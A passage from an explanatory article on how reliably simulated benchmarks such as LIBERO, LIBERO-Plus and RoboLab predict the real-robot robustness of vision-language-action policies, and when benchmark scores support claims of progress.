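The simulated part of the study used a single arm, three coloured cubes and different versions of the models, so it can't confirm these results. π0's success at picking up a cube fell by only 2 to 5 points when the cubes, lighting and clutter changed together, but OpenVLA-OFT never picked one up even in the usual scene. The real-robot figures also have a minor inconsistency, since Zhang and colleagues say they ran 50 trials per task, which can't produce some of the reported rates, such as 87%.

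Other checks are much smaller. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compares simulated and real results for three policies on one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both settings, and the third failed in both. This agreement is encouraging, but it could easily be due to chance.

### How faithful is the simulator for each kind of test?

**A moved camera** is the easiest of the three to simulate. The pinhole formula gives each object's position in the image, so a simulator can reproduce the effect of sliding or turning the camera almost exactly. But real lenses bend straight lines, and real images contain noise, motion blur and automatic exposure changes that a simulator only approximates.

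Sedlacek and colleagues measured part of this visual gap by replaying the same robot motion in both settings and comparing which parts of the image π0 used. The similarity was 0.85 out of 1, but they don't report the score for two unrelated scenes, so it is hard to tell how good that is. The real-robot test with held-out cameras described earlier is another reason for caution, because the agreement term helped with a higher camera on the real robot but did harm with one in the simulator.

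With **an unfamiliar tool**, the tip offset carries over to a real robot if the tester measures it correctly, but whether the tool slips in the gripper depends on friction, mass and finger stiffness. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RoboLab has few tasks that require precise force or complex friction. Roboticist Chris Paxton, quoted in Understanding Robots, says that getting friction, masses and contact right becomes harder as a simulation grows.

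Tuning the arm doesn't solve this, because the 14 parameters that Sedlacek and colleagues adjusted describe friction and inertia in the robot's joints, not how a rod sits between its fingers. If the robot presses a button with a force of 2 N, a 15 cm rod puts a torque of 0.3 N·m on the grip, and a 20 cm rod puts 0.4 N·m on it. If the longer rod turns 5° in the fingers, its tip rises 1.7 cm, which may leave the button unpressed.

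The tool scenarios fix the rod in the gripper, so they test whether the policy adjusts for the tool's shape but leave out slipping. A policy that fails this test will probably also fail on a real robot, but one that passes could still fail there because a real tool can slip. This makes A²-VLA's trials on a real robot valuable, although they don't include a matching simulated test of the same policy.

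**An approaching person** is the part that the simulator reproduces least faithfully. A replayed person doesn't react to the robot, and the tester also has to guess where people will come from. Fetch Robotics guessed wrong when it simulated a robot for picking goods in a warehouse. It assumed that people would always go to the nearest robot, but they didn't, and the company said the mismatch "had a huge impact on the performance of our algorithms".

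A similar mistake could distort a collision rate. Suppose a robot hits 2% of people who approach from its left and 20% of those who approach from its right. If the simulation sends equal numbers from each side, the collision rate is 11%. If 90% of people in the real kitchen come from the right, it is 18.2%. Testers should report each direction separately so that anyone who later observes real people can recalculate the average. The recalculated rate could still be wrong if real people react to the robot differently from simulated ones.

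### Do LIBERO tests only measure overfitting?

NVIDIA's objection to testing a policy in the simulator it was fine-tuned in also applies to the performance drops in LIBERO-Plus. Training a policy on a few hundred demonstrations from one fixed camera does little to prepare it for another. If it fails after a camera shift, the failure may therefore result from that small dataset and not from a general weakness of VLA models.

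There is good evidence that policies on real robots fail in the same ways as policies in the simulator when they also learned from a few demonstrations. ACT lost 30 points on the real two-armed robot when the objects moved, and π0.5's success at putting toast in a toaster halved after a modest camera shift. But these policies could have overfitted to their own small datasets, so the results show only that the problem also occurs outside simulation.

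Simulator tests predict the size of failures on a real robot less reliably. π0's success rate fell to 0% in LIBERO-PRO when objects moved slightly, but it lost only 5.5 points on the real two-armed robot. Zhang and colleagues had varied the objects' starting positions in the demonstrations, which probably explains much of the difference. Some of their test positions may therefore not have been out of distribution.

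Policies with broader training are a better test of the objection. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that policies trained on DROID, which includes many camera positions, don't always fail in the same order. The table gives success rates (%) on two simple tasks in simulation.

| Change | π0.5 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting, four kinds | 90 to 100 | 70 to 100 |
| Background | 85 | 70 |
| Table texture | 87.5 | 60 |
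| Objects moved by up to 30 cm | 62.5 | 35 |
| External camera moved | 85 | 45 |
| Wrist camera moved | 60 | 25 |

Moving the external camera reduced π0.5's performance no more than changing the background did, whereas in LIBERO-Plus it was one of the two most harmful changes. For π0-FAST, moving the camera was still more harmful than changing the background.

Sedlacek and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulation with π0, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5, all fine-tuned on DROID. They ranked 15 changes by the typical difference each made to a policy's progress:

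$$\text{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{MT}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r^{\text{changed}}_{m,t} - r^{\text{unchanged}}_{m,t}\right)^2}$$

Here $r$ is the average progress of policy $m$ on task $t$ over 25 episodes, on a scale from 0 to 1. An object the policy had never handled ranked first, a moved object second and extra objects third. A new object size or shape ranked sixth, and the moved camera eighth. In some cases, π0 and π0-FAST did better with the moved camera.

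The order near the bottom is unreliable. If progress varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 0.35, a change with no effect would still score about 0.10 by chance, and the mildest visual changes scored only slightly higher. But the results suggest that the camera ranks at the top of LIBERO-Plus largely because of training with one fixed camera.

So the reply is right about the kinds of failure, but the evidence doesn't support applying LIBERO's ranking to every VLA model. The LIBERO results are still relevant to the many laboratories that fine-tune a policy on a few hundred demonstrations from one fixed camera.

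High scores on the unchanged LIBERO tasks are less informative. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) lists RoboLab scores as of 29 October 2026, and the best generalist robot policy among them succeeds in 36.8% of episodes. π0.5 succeeds in 28.0%. RoboLab's tasks are different and often harder, so overfitting isn't the only possible reason for the gap between LIBERO and RoboLab scores. Training in LIBERO can also transfer to another simulator, though this doesn't show transfer to a real robot. In the same paper, one model's success on RoboLab's simple tasks rose from 5.2% to 28.6% after it practised by trial and error only in LIBERO.

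### When does a benchmark score support a claim of progress?

Song and colleagues reviewed 582 papers on VLA models from 2023 to May 2026. They argue that a score supports a claim of progress only if it meets four conditions, and that current practice fails all of them:

- The benchmark separates the best models. Many now score above 98% on LIBERO, so differences of a point or two may come from the random seed or the choice of saved model.
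- The metrics measure the ability in question. Only 4.0% of the papers report a safety measure and 16.7% report confidence intervals or similar.
- The real-world procedure allows comparison between papers. Most laboratories use their own robots, objects and rules for success, often with only 10 to 20 trials per task.
- The step from the benchmark to real use is justified. Song and colleagues give correlations with real results of 0.90 to 0.92 for simulators calibrated to the real set-up, and 0.5 to 0.7 for others.

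The survey has not been peer-reviewed, and it relies on correlations reported by the benchmarks' own developers. Its conclusion about the fourth condition is also too broad, because SIMPLER and REALM do justify that step for the setups they simulate.

LIBERO-Plus does better than LIBERO on the first condition because its scores still differ widely between models. To meet the fourth condition, testers could repeat a few of the changes on a real robot. For example, they could run 57 starting states once unchanged, once in dim light and once with a moved camera, for a total of 171 trials. That is usually enough to detect a 20-point drop from either change. Understanding Robots reports that one company ran 160 trials on six robots in a day and a half, so this check is practical for a well-equipped laboratory.
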